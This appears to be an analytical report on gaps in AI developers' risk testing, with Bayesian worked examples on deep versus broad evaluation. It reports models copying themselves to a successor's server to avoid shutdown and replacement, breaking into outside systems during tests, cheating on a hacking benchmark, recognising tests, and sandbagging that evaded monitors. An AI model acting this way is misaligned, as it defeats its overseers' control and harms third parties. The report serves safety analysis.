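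Apollo Research ran two further tests. In one, Muse Spark completed several short tasks when told to sabotage another model's training. In the other, it learned that the company planned to shut it down and replace it with a successor whose goals differed from its own. When strongly prompted to pursue its goal, it often copied itself to the successor's server and took the successor's place. Meta reported both results but did not use them in its rating because it considered the scenarios too simple and artificial. That criticism is fair, but excluding the results leaves self-copying in much the same position as at OpenAI.

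In July, Meta began selling access to a stronger version that can use tools. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) gives a harmful-action rate of 1.1% on Agentic Misalignment, a large improvement just as the model was about to be used as an agent. However, the test is public, and the earlier Muse Spark's output on public benchmarks often mentioned that it was being tested, so some of the improvement may come from the model recognising the test. Meta could not rule out that, before safeguards, the new model was high-risk in cybersecurity as well as in chemistry and biology, but it again rated loss of control "moderate or lower". The report's contents page no longer lists a section on the emerging risks that included self-copying.

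When Meta released Muse Wonder in October, the model card still covered the same three domains, and Meta promised a full report with more safety evaluations "soon", according to Help Net Security's *Meta outlines Muse Wonder safeguards for AI agents acting on your behalf* (2026). The framework calls for such reports "in a timely manner" but sets no deadline.

### A break-in during testing

On 5 August, less than four weeks after the report on Muse Spark 1.1, Meta disclosed that the model had broken into a real organisation's systems during a cybersecurity evaluation. The AI Incident Database's *Muse Spark 1.1* entry says that Meta was running the evaluation with the security company Irregular, and that a mistake in setting up the test environment had given the model internet access. The model then exploited a security flaw in an outside service. Two days after the disclosure, US senator Lisa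 Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, questioning the company's containment, its monitoring and how it authorises weaker safeguards for tests.

The break-in happened in a domain that Meta had listed from the beginning, so a longer list alone would not have prevented it. It also shows that a low benchmark score guarantees little, because a real service can be much easier to break into than a difficult test. Muse Spark 1.1 had solved only 0.8% of the tasks in ExploitGym, the hacking test that OpenAI's models were trying to cheat on when they attacked Hugging Face, while GPT-5.5 solved 14.8%.

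The incident is more directly relevant to containment, which Meta had named in April as one of the controls whose failure could lead to catastrophe. Meta had left containment on the research list because it thought the available tests were too immature. The incident resulted from human error, so it doesn't show that the model could have escaped from a properly built environment. But Meta can check its own test environments without a mature test of a model's ability to escape. It could require someone to confirm before each hacking evaluation that the environment has no route to the internet, and publish the result with the model's scores.

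## Why deep testing in some domains does not make up for gaps in others

OpenAI's system cards have dozens of pages on biology, hacking and AI self-improvement, and few or none on persuasion, self-replication or nuclear weapons. Deep testing in the main domains generally doesn't make up for these gaps, because a model that is harmless in biology can still be dangerous in a domain nobody tested. But if the untested domains are very unlikely to be dangerous, a developer does better to improve the tests it already has.

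### The argument from total risk

The case against relying on depth has two premises:

- A developer deciding on a release should consider the total risk, meaning the chance of severe harm from any source.
- A test mainly reduces uncertainty about its own domain. A virology exam says a lot about biological weapons and almost nothing about whether a model can sway voters.

If both are true, deeper testing in some domains can reduce the total risk, but not below the risk from the untested domains.

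The floor reflects what the developer knows, so it can be high even if the model is harmless. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines a system's uncharacterized abilities as the relevant abilities that no one has assessed. It cautions that gaps in testing create uncertainty but don't prove a hidden danger exists.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that an estimate of a very unlikely disaster's risk holds only if the argument behind it is sound, and that the chance of a flaw in the argument can be far larger than the estimated risk. Suppose a developer calculates a one-in-a-million chance of a disaster, but there is a one-in-a-hundred chance that it has overlooked a way the disaster could happen. Refining the estimate to one in ten million would then achieve very little.

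### A worked example

Suppose a model has an independent 10% chance of being dangerous in each of five domains before any testing. The model passes the developer's tests in three domains, but the developer does not test the other two.

A pass lowers the risk in a domain, but by how much depends on how many dangerous models the test catches. Imagine 1,000 models, of which 100 are dangerous in biology. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models stops 80 of them and lets 20 through. If it never fails a harmless model, the other 900 also pass. Of the 920 models that pass, 20 are dangerous, or about 2.2%. In the form of Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence:

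P(dangerous, given a pass) = (0.1 × 0.2) ÷ (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.02 ÷ 0.92 ≈ 0.022

If the test also wrongly failed 10% of harmless models, the result would barely change, rising to 2.4%.

The model is safe overall only if it is safe in all five domains. The chance of that is 0.978 for each tested domain and 0.9 for each untested one, all multiplied together:

P(at least one domain dangerous) = 1 − (0.978³ × 0.9²) ≈ 24.2%

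The table shows the same calculation for better tests and for wider but weaker testing. In its last column, the two domains the developer might skip each start with a 1% chance of danger, while the other three stay at 10%.

| Testing, with a pass on every test | Total risk if all five domains start at 10% | Total risk if the two neglected domains start at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| No tests | 41.0% | 28.6% |
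| Three domains, catching 80% of dangerous models | 24.2% | 8.2% |
| Three domains, catching 95% | 20.3% | 3.6% |
| Three domains, perfect tests | 19.0% | 2.0% |
| All five domains, catching 70% | 15.1% | 9.9% |

If a model starts with a 10% chance of being dangerous in each of five domains, perfect tests in three of them still leave a 19% chance that it is dangerous in at least one of the two untested domains. Imperfect tests in all five would leave a lower chance, as long as they caught more than about 62% of dangerous models.

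The result reverses when the untested domains each start with a 1% risk. The risk from leaving them untested then falls to about 2%, and three tests that catch 95% of dangerous models leave much less total risk than five that catch 70%. A developer who believes the untested domains are this safe is right to focus on testing the others deeply.

OpenAI rated its recent flagship models High or Critical in biology and cybersecurity and added safeguards, so these models did not pass in those domains as in the example. The remaining risk there is mostly that the safeguards will fail, but lowering that risk still does not make a domain without tests or safeguards any safer.

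### How likely the untested domains are to be dangerous

Much of the dispute over narrow frameworks is therefore about whether the starting figure for the missing domains should be closer to 10% or 1%. No one has measured this figure, but the cases give some indication of it.

A low figure is easiest to defend for nuclear weapons, at least for small groups, because a model can't supply enriched uranium. Persuasion also gets a low figure under OpenAI's definition of severe harm, because most of its measured effect fades within months, but the figure would be much higher if damage to an election counted as severe. A low figure is hard to defend for long-range autonomy after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026.

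Results in the tracked domains are a reason for caution about the domains OpenAI left out. OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High or Critical in all three tracked domains about 19 months after it published version 2 of its framework. But it had chosen to track these domains partly because it expected danger there, so the ones it left out are probably less risky than this record suggests.

Cyber evaluations also provide the best evidence for the value of deep testing. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, reports that the company concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra, based on expert assessments and a few days of internal evaluations. A shallow test would have been less likely to separate High from Critical, and OpenAI's treatment of the model depended on that difference.

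### Stakes and the alternatives to a release

The example counts every disaster as equally bad, which favours testing more domains. Suppose instead that each domain still starts with a 10% chance of disaster, but a disaster would do ten units of harm in any of the three tested domains and one unit in any untested domain. Deeper testing then works much better than broader testing. If the tests catch 80% of disasters in the three domains, the expected harm is about 0.85 units. Raising that to 95% cuts the expected harm to 0.37, while spreading weaker tests over all five domains increases it to 1.03.

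Differences in stakes are a good reason to test for engineered pandemics before dirty bombs, but not to skip nuclear weapons or self-replication, whose worst outcomes are at least as bad as those of a large cyberattack. A developer that relies on this argument would need to show that the domains it leaves out are the less harmful ones. In OpenAI's case, that is true of only some of them.

Another objection is that refusing to release a model also has untested risks. Kaplan and Garrick (1981) made a similar argument in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* when defending a major US study of nuclear reactor accidents. Critics had said they would never trust the study's results because any list of accidents is finite while the real list is infinite. Kaplan and Garrick agreed that the list was incomplete but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors, because the alternatives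 also have incomplete lists of dangers. Incompleteness alone therefore can't favour one option over the other.

The same is true of AI releases. If OpenAI had held back Astra, its customers would have gone on using GPT-5.6 Sol or a competitor's model, neither of which had complete tests. The relevant risk is therefore the risk that the new model adds. This may be small for a slightly better version of an existing model, because years of use are a kind of test. It could be large for a model that can do something new, such as work alone for days, and an old list of domains is most likely to be out of date for such a model.

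### What a test in one domain reveals about another

The example also assumes that the domains are independent, but a model's abilities overlap, and a hacking test can provide evidence about autonomy. OpenAI made this inference when it took GPT-5.3-Codex's progress through simulated networks as a sign of improved long-horizon autonomy.

When dangerous capabilities overlap, testing one domain can considerably reduce the risk that remains in an untested one. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of being a dangerous hacker and a 10% chance of being dangerously autonomous, and 80% of dangerously autonomous models are also dangerous hackers. If the model passes a hacking test that catches 95% of dangerous hackers, its chance of being dangerously autonomous falls from 10% to about 2.7%, although nobody has tested its autonomy.

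Conversely, if the model fails the hacking test, its chance of being dangerously autonomous rises to 80%. A developer can therefore use overlap as reassurance only when its model passes. Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, so on these assumptions its hacking results were a strong reason to test its autonomy directly.

Abilities overlap more in some domains than in others. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani et al., 2025) cites research which found that general ability often explains high scores on safety benchmarks, which suggests a common factor behind many results. But the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) describes AI capabilities as "jagged", meaning that leading systems can excel at hard tasks and fail at apparently simpler ones. Persuasiveness can also change a lot in the later stages of training, as it did between two versions of GPT-4o, so a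 coding score may be a poor guide to it.

It is reasonable to treat hacking tests as partial evidence about self-replication, which requires some of the same skills. The same argument is weak for persuasion, and nuclear engineering is so different from what most current tests cover that no one can tell whether their results apply to it.

### Safeguards that work across domains

Some protections don't depend on the type of harm. Strong security makes it harder to steal a model's weights, whatever the thief wants them for. OpenAI can claim in a safeguards report that a misaligned model lacks the permissions or output channels to cause harm. Such a restriction could stop sabotage as well as a cyberattack.

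If one safeguard independently stopped nine out of ten disasters in every domain, it would reduce each untested domain's risk from 10% to 1%. The floor would then be the same as if each of those risks had started at 1%, and the developer would not have needed any new tests.

The nine-in-ten figure would need testing in the domains concerned, because a classifier that recognises questions about pathogens won't necessarily recognise an influence campaign. Even within the broad subject of misbehaviour, OpenAI's monitors succeeded against Astra's instructed sabotage but not against its sandbagging. And if a developer relies on one monitoring system for all its untested domains, a model that evades that system is unsupervised in all of them.

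### When monitoring can replace a test

Monitoring after release can adequately replace testing before release if harm builds up slowly and the developer can see it and still act on it. Many influence campaigns meet these conditions, including the Russian and Iranian ones that OpenAI caught in 2026. OpenAI also monitored limited use of its long-running model and found problems that its tests had missed.

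OpenAI's requirement that a tracked harm be instantaneous or irremediable makes sense, because the company can test in advance for harms it can't repair and monitor the rest. But it did not use this principle to decide whether to track autonomy or nuclear weapons, even though the harm from a nuclear explosion is irremediable.

Monitoring that starts only at release also comes too late for damage a model does during development or testing, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Meta could not monitor models whose weights people had downloaded. And developers promise little monitoring for dangers they haven't listed. Nine of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed scored 10% or less for describing how they would look for new kinds of risk after release.

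### When a poor test is worse than none

The worked example may overstate the practical value of broad testing because its calculation uses the test's true catch rate, which developers rarely know. In that calculation, a pass never raises the risk, so even a very weak test seems worth adding.

Suppose a developer believes that its tests in five domains each catch 70% of dangerous models, when they catch only 10%. If a model passes all five, the developer will think the total risk is 15.1%. The true figure is 37.9%, only slightly lower than with no tests. If the developer's limit is 20%, it will release a model it would have held back had it known how weak its tests were.

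Prandi and colleagues found signs of this problem in public benchmarks. They used a language model to sort 194,955 questions from six widely used benchmarks by the capabilities and tendencies named in the EU's Code of Practice. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned hallucination and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance. No questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. Most of the questions that appeared to cover manipulation were about hallucination and bias. A company that cited those questions as its manipulation test would mislead readers more than one that admitted it had no test.

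The zeros are less serious than they sound, because two of the benchmarks, one of general knowledge and one of social bias, supplied almost 90% of the questions, and neither would be expected to test self-replication. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) examined 40 core benchmarks designed for agents and found six that mainly concern autonomy and control, including tests of self-replication, covert sabotage and resistance to shutdown. But it also warns that a category can look well covered even when the methods used to test it are narrow.

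OpenAI's nuclear refusal tests could mislead readers in a similar way. A reader who takes a high refusal rate to mean that the model lacks nuclear knowledge would be better off without the score.

These examples are a reason to publish what is known about a test's catch rate, and to call the result inconclusive when that rate is unknown. They don't justify leaving a domain out, because a developer with no test can also be overconfident if it assumes the domain is safe.

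### Why the least understood domains are left out

A domain can't become a Tracked Category at OpenAI unless it is measurable. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes the Tracked Categories as established areas with "mature evaluations". To build a mature evaluation, researchers need to know which abilities lead to harm, which tasks require those abilities, and what score should cause alarm. The requirement therefore tends to exclude the domains that people understand least, where a developer has the least reason to be confident that its model is safe.

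Adding the missing tests would still leave some dangers uncovered. Nobody can build a test for a danger that nobody has named, as thezvi's objection to planning only for named dangers implies.

The exclusion can also sustain itself. OpenAI has to keep its hacking tests up to date for the next release, but it has no such deadline for a self-replication test, so that work can wait and the domain remains hard to measure. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) note that the initial choice of scope determines which impacts an organisation emphasises and how it measures success. They also warn that an area where they found few open problems is not necessarily mature or unimportant, since it may be too poorly understood for anyone to state its problems clearly.

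This explanation has limits. OpenAI's criterion also allows for tests that nobody has built yet, and the company kept AI self-improvement as a Tracked Category despite a flawed test. Persuasion doesn't fit at all, because OpenAI dropped it even though several tests for it already existed. The selection effect explains the treatment of autonomy and self-replication best, and it explains part of the treatment of nuclear weapons.

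*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (Coggins, Saeri and colleagues, 2025) compares version 2 of the framework with the MIT AI Risk Repository to measure how much falls outside OpenAI's scope. The repository sorts more than 1,600 risks from the literature into 24 categories. The framework calls for some evaluation in three of them and some research in another three, and only allows evaluation in the remaining 18. Coverage is incomplete even in the three categories where it calls for evaluation. In the one that contains cyberattacks and weapons, it does not call for tests of whether models can help with lethal autonomous weapons or high-yield explosives.

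That leaves 21 of 24 categories without required evaluation, but this count is a poor measure of the gaps in testing for severe harm. The categories include unequal performance across groups, environmental harm and the welfare of AI systems. These may matter a great deal, but they could not plausibly cause thousands of sudden deaths, and OpenAI has other policies for some of them. A better count would include only the categories that could lead to severe harm, though people would disagree about which those are.

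### How people read a summary of results

"Below High in all Tracked Categories" covers only three domains. A reader who doesn't know which domains are tracked, or who assumes they include every serious risk, could mistake it for a rating of the model's overall risk.

Under its 2023 framework, OpenAI gave each model an overall rating, which encouraged a single verdict. It has since dropped that rating, but some press coverage of the 2025 change still treated the framework as a general test of safety. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) said the company uses the framework "to decide whether AI models are safe". The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* said that OpenAI considers a capability relevant to risk only if it meets all five criteria, which is a misreading because OpenAI also sees a potential for severe harm in its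 Research Categories.

Fortune ran Goldman and Kahn's report under a headline stating that OpenAI no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. This wording also makes a decision about scope look like a judgement about danger, though OpenAI made that reading easy by saying that persuasion did not fit its criteria.

An experiment suggests why omissions are easy to miss. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) showed people diagrams of the reasons a car might fail to start, some with whole branches missing. People should have put much more weight on causes outside the diagram when it left out major ones, but they barely noticed what was missing. Readers of a system card are probably even less likely to notice a missing risk, because few of them could list the ways an AI model might cause a disaster, whereas almost everyone has some experience of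 cars.

All of this evidence is indirect. The news stories are about the framework, not a model's ratings, and three stories are too few to show how most readers think. The journalists also knew that persuasion was missing because OpenAI had just announced its removal, and a routine system card contains no such announcement. Nobody appears to have tested how people understand the ratings. A cheap experiment would give two groups the same summary, add a list of untested domains to one group's copy, and ask both how likely the model is to cause severe harm.

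### The cases compared

| Domain | Reason for leaving it out | Main substitute | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion (OpenAI) | Did not fit the criteria; partly a problem for society | Usage rules and investigations | AI out-persuaded elite debaters, but most of the effect faded; OpenAI caught some campaigns |
| Long-range autonomy (OpenAI) | Immature threat models | Proxy tests, then wider monitoring | Models attacked another company over several days |
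| Self-replication (OpenAI) | Immature threat models | Occasional outside evaluation | Skills grew quickly in simplified tests; no confirmed real case |
| Sandbagging (OpenAI) | Not yet ready for tracking; mainly a threat to other tests | Outside tests and monitors | Monitors missed most of Astra's instructed failures |
| Nuclear weapons (OpenAI) | Classified knowledge and physical barriers | Refusals and promised government consultation | None in public |
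| Loss of control (Meta, 2025) | None given for this domain | Workshops to find new risks | Meta added it in 2026; test results were mixed |

Only some of the reasons developers give for excluding a domain weaken over time. A lack of mature threat models is temporary, and OpenAI's claim that it lacked them for autonomy was much stronger in April 2025 than at the end of 2026. Nuclear weapons design will remain classified, but a government can run the tests. Developers exclude persuasion largely because of a value judgement, which new evidence may not change.

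The substitutes are easier to judge where someone has tested them. OpenAI tested its monitors against sandbagging and found that they mostly failed, a discouraging result but much more useful than an untested assurance. Investigations of influence campaigns have a record of success, although no one knows how many campaigns they miss. For nuclear weapons, the public has no evidence about whether the substitute works.

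In persuasion, autonomy and sandbagging, later tests or events revealed more ability than most people would have guessed from the lack of a required test. That counts against a starting estimate as low as 1%. But there are few such cases, and researchers probably looked hardest where they expected to find something. Supporters of narrow frameworks can also point out that none of the omitted domains had led to severe harm, as OpenAI defines it, by December 2026.

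### Remedies and their costs

The easiest remedy is to list the untested domains in the opening summary of every system card, with a reason for each. This would not lower the risk, but it would show readers where the evidence of safety is weakest. Developers could start with the four systemic risks in the EU's Code and OpenAI's Research Categories. Covering all 24 categories in the MIT repository could bury the important gaps among minor ones. Developers might reasonably worry that disclosing a specific weakness would help attackers, but a statement that persuasion was not tested would give attackers very little useful information.

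Simple screening tests in every domain would reduce the total risk. In the example where three tests catch 95% of dangerous models and the total risk is 20.3%, adding screens that catch only half of the dangerous models in the other two domains would cut the total to 11.7%. Making the three original tests perfect would cut it only to 19%.

Each added screen would make a false alarm more likely. If a developer screened for 20 dangers and each screen wrongly flagged 5% of harmless models, a harmless model would have a 64% chance of setting off at least one. Each alarm would require a closer look and perhaps a delay. The developer could raise the score that triggers an alarm, but would then miss more of the dangerous models. Google DeepMind (2025) has a structure that could help. In April 2026 it added Tracked Capability Levels in certain domains, below the Critical Capability Levels that call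 for its strictest measures. A screen could similarly lead to more testing instead of an immediate halt.

No screen can cover a danger that nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick proposed adding an "other" category to the list of accidents and giving it a probability like any other entry. They argued that there is always some evidence for this probability, because an accident of an unlisted kind has not yet happened, or it would be on the list. Bayes' theorem can turn that record into an estimate. Suppose developers had released 50 frontier models without an unlisted catastrophe. If every possible frequency is treated as equally likely at the start, a simple form of the calculation gives a chance of one in 52, or about 2%, for the next release.

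A developer that accepted a total risk of 5% per release would then hold about 2% in reserve and have to keep its listed risks below roughly 3%. The size of the reserve would be disputable. Past models were weaker than the next one will be, so a clean record is less reassuring for AI than for a reactor that has run unchanged for years. A large reserve could hold back a useful model on the basis of a guess, and a developer could choose a small one to suit its launch date. Even in nuclear power, often considered the most mature field for such calculations, Garrick later wrote that incompleteness stood out above all other criticisms of quantitative risk analysis. A developer could also release a new kind of model to a small group first, which serves the same purpose as a percentage reserve but takes time and reduces revenue.

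Outside review of the list of risk domains would address the developer's freedom to choose which dangers its framework covers. OpenAI already takes outside advice on its list. A stronger arrangement would let independent reviewers examine the list before testing begins, name any domain they think is missing, and publish their objections with the system card. METR's review of Anthropic's pilot sabotage report is a partial precedent.

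Reviewers would need access to unreleased models and confidential plans, and a developer could choose friendly reviewers or delay their criticism. None of the twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' study had promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference. Reviewers could also do harm by asking for tests in too many domains, since only the developer pays for them. A fixed testing budget could limit this. Reviewers could still demand a test for self-replication, for example, but they would have to say which existing biology or hacking test the developer should shorten.
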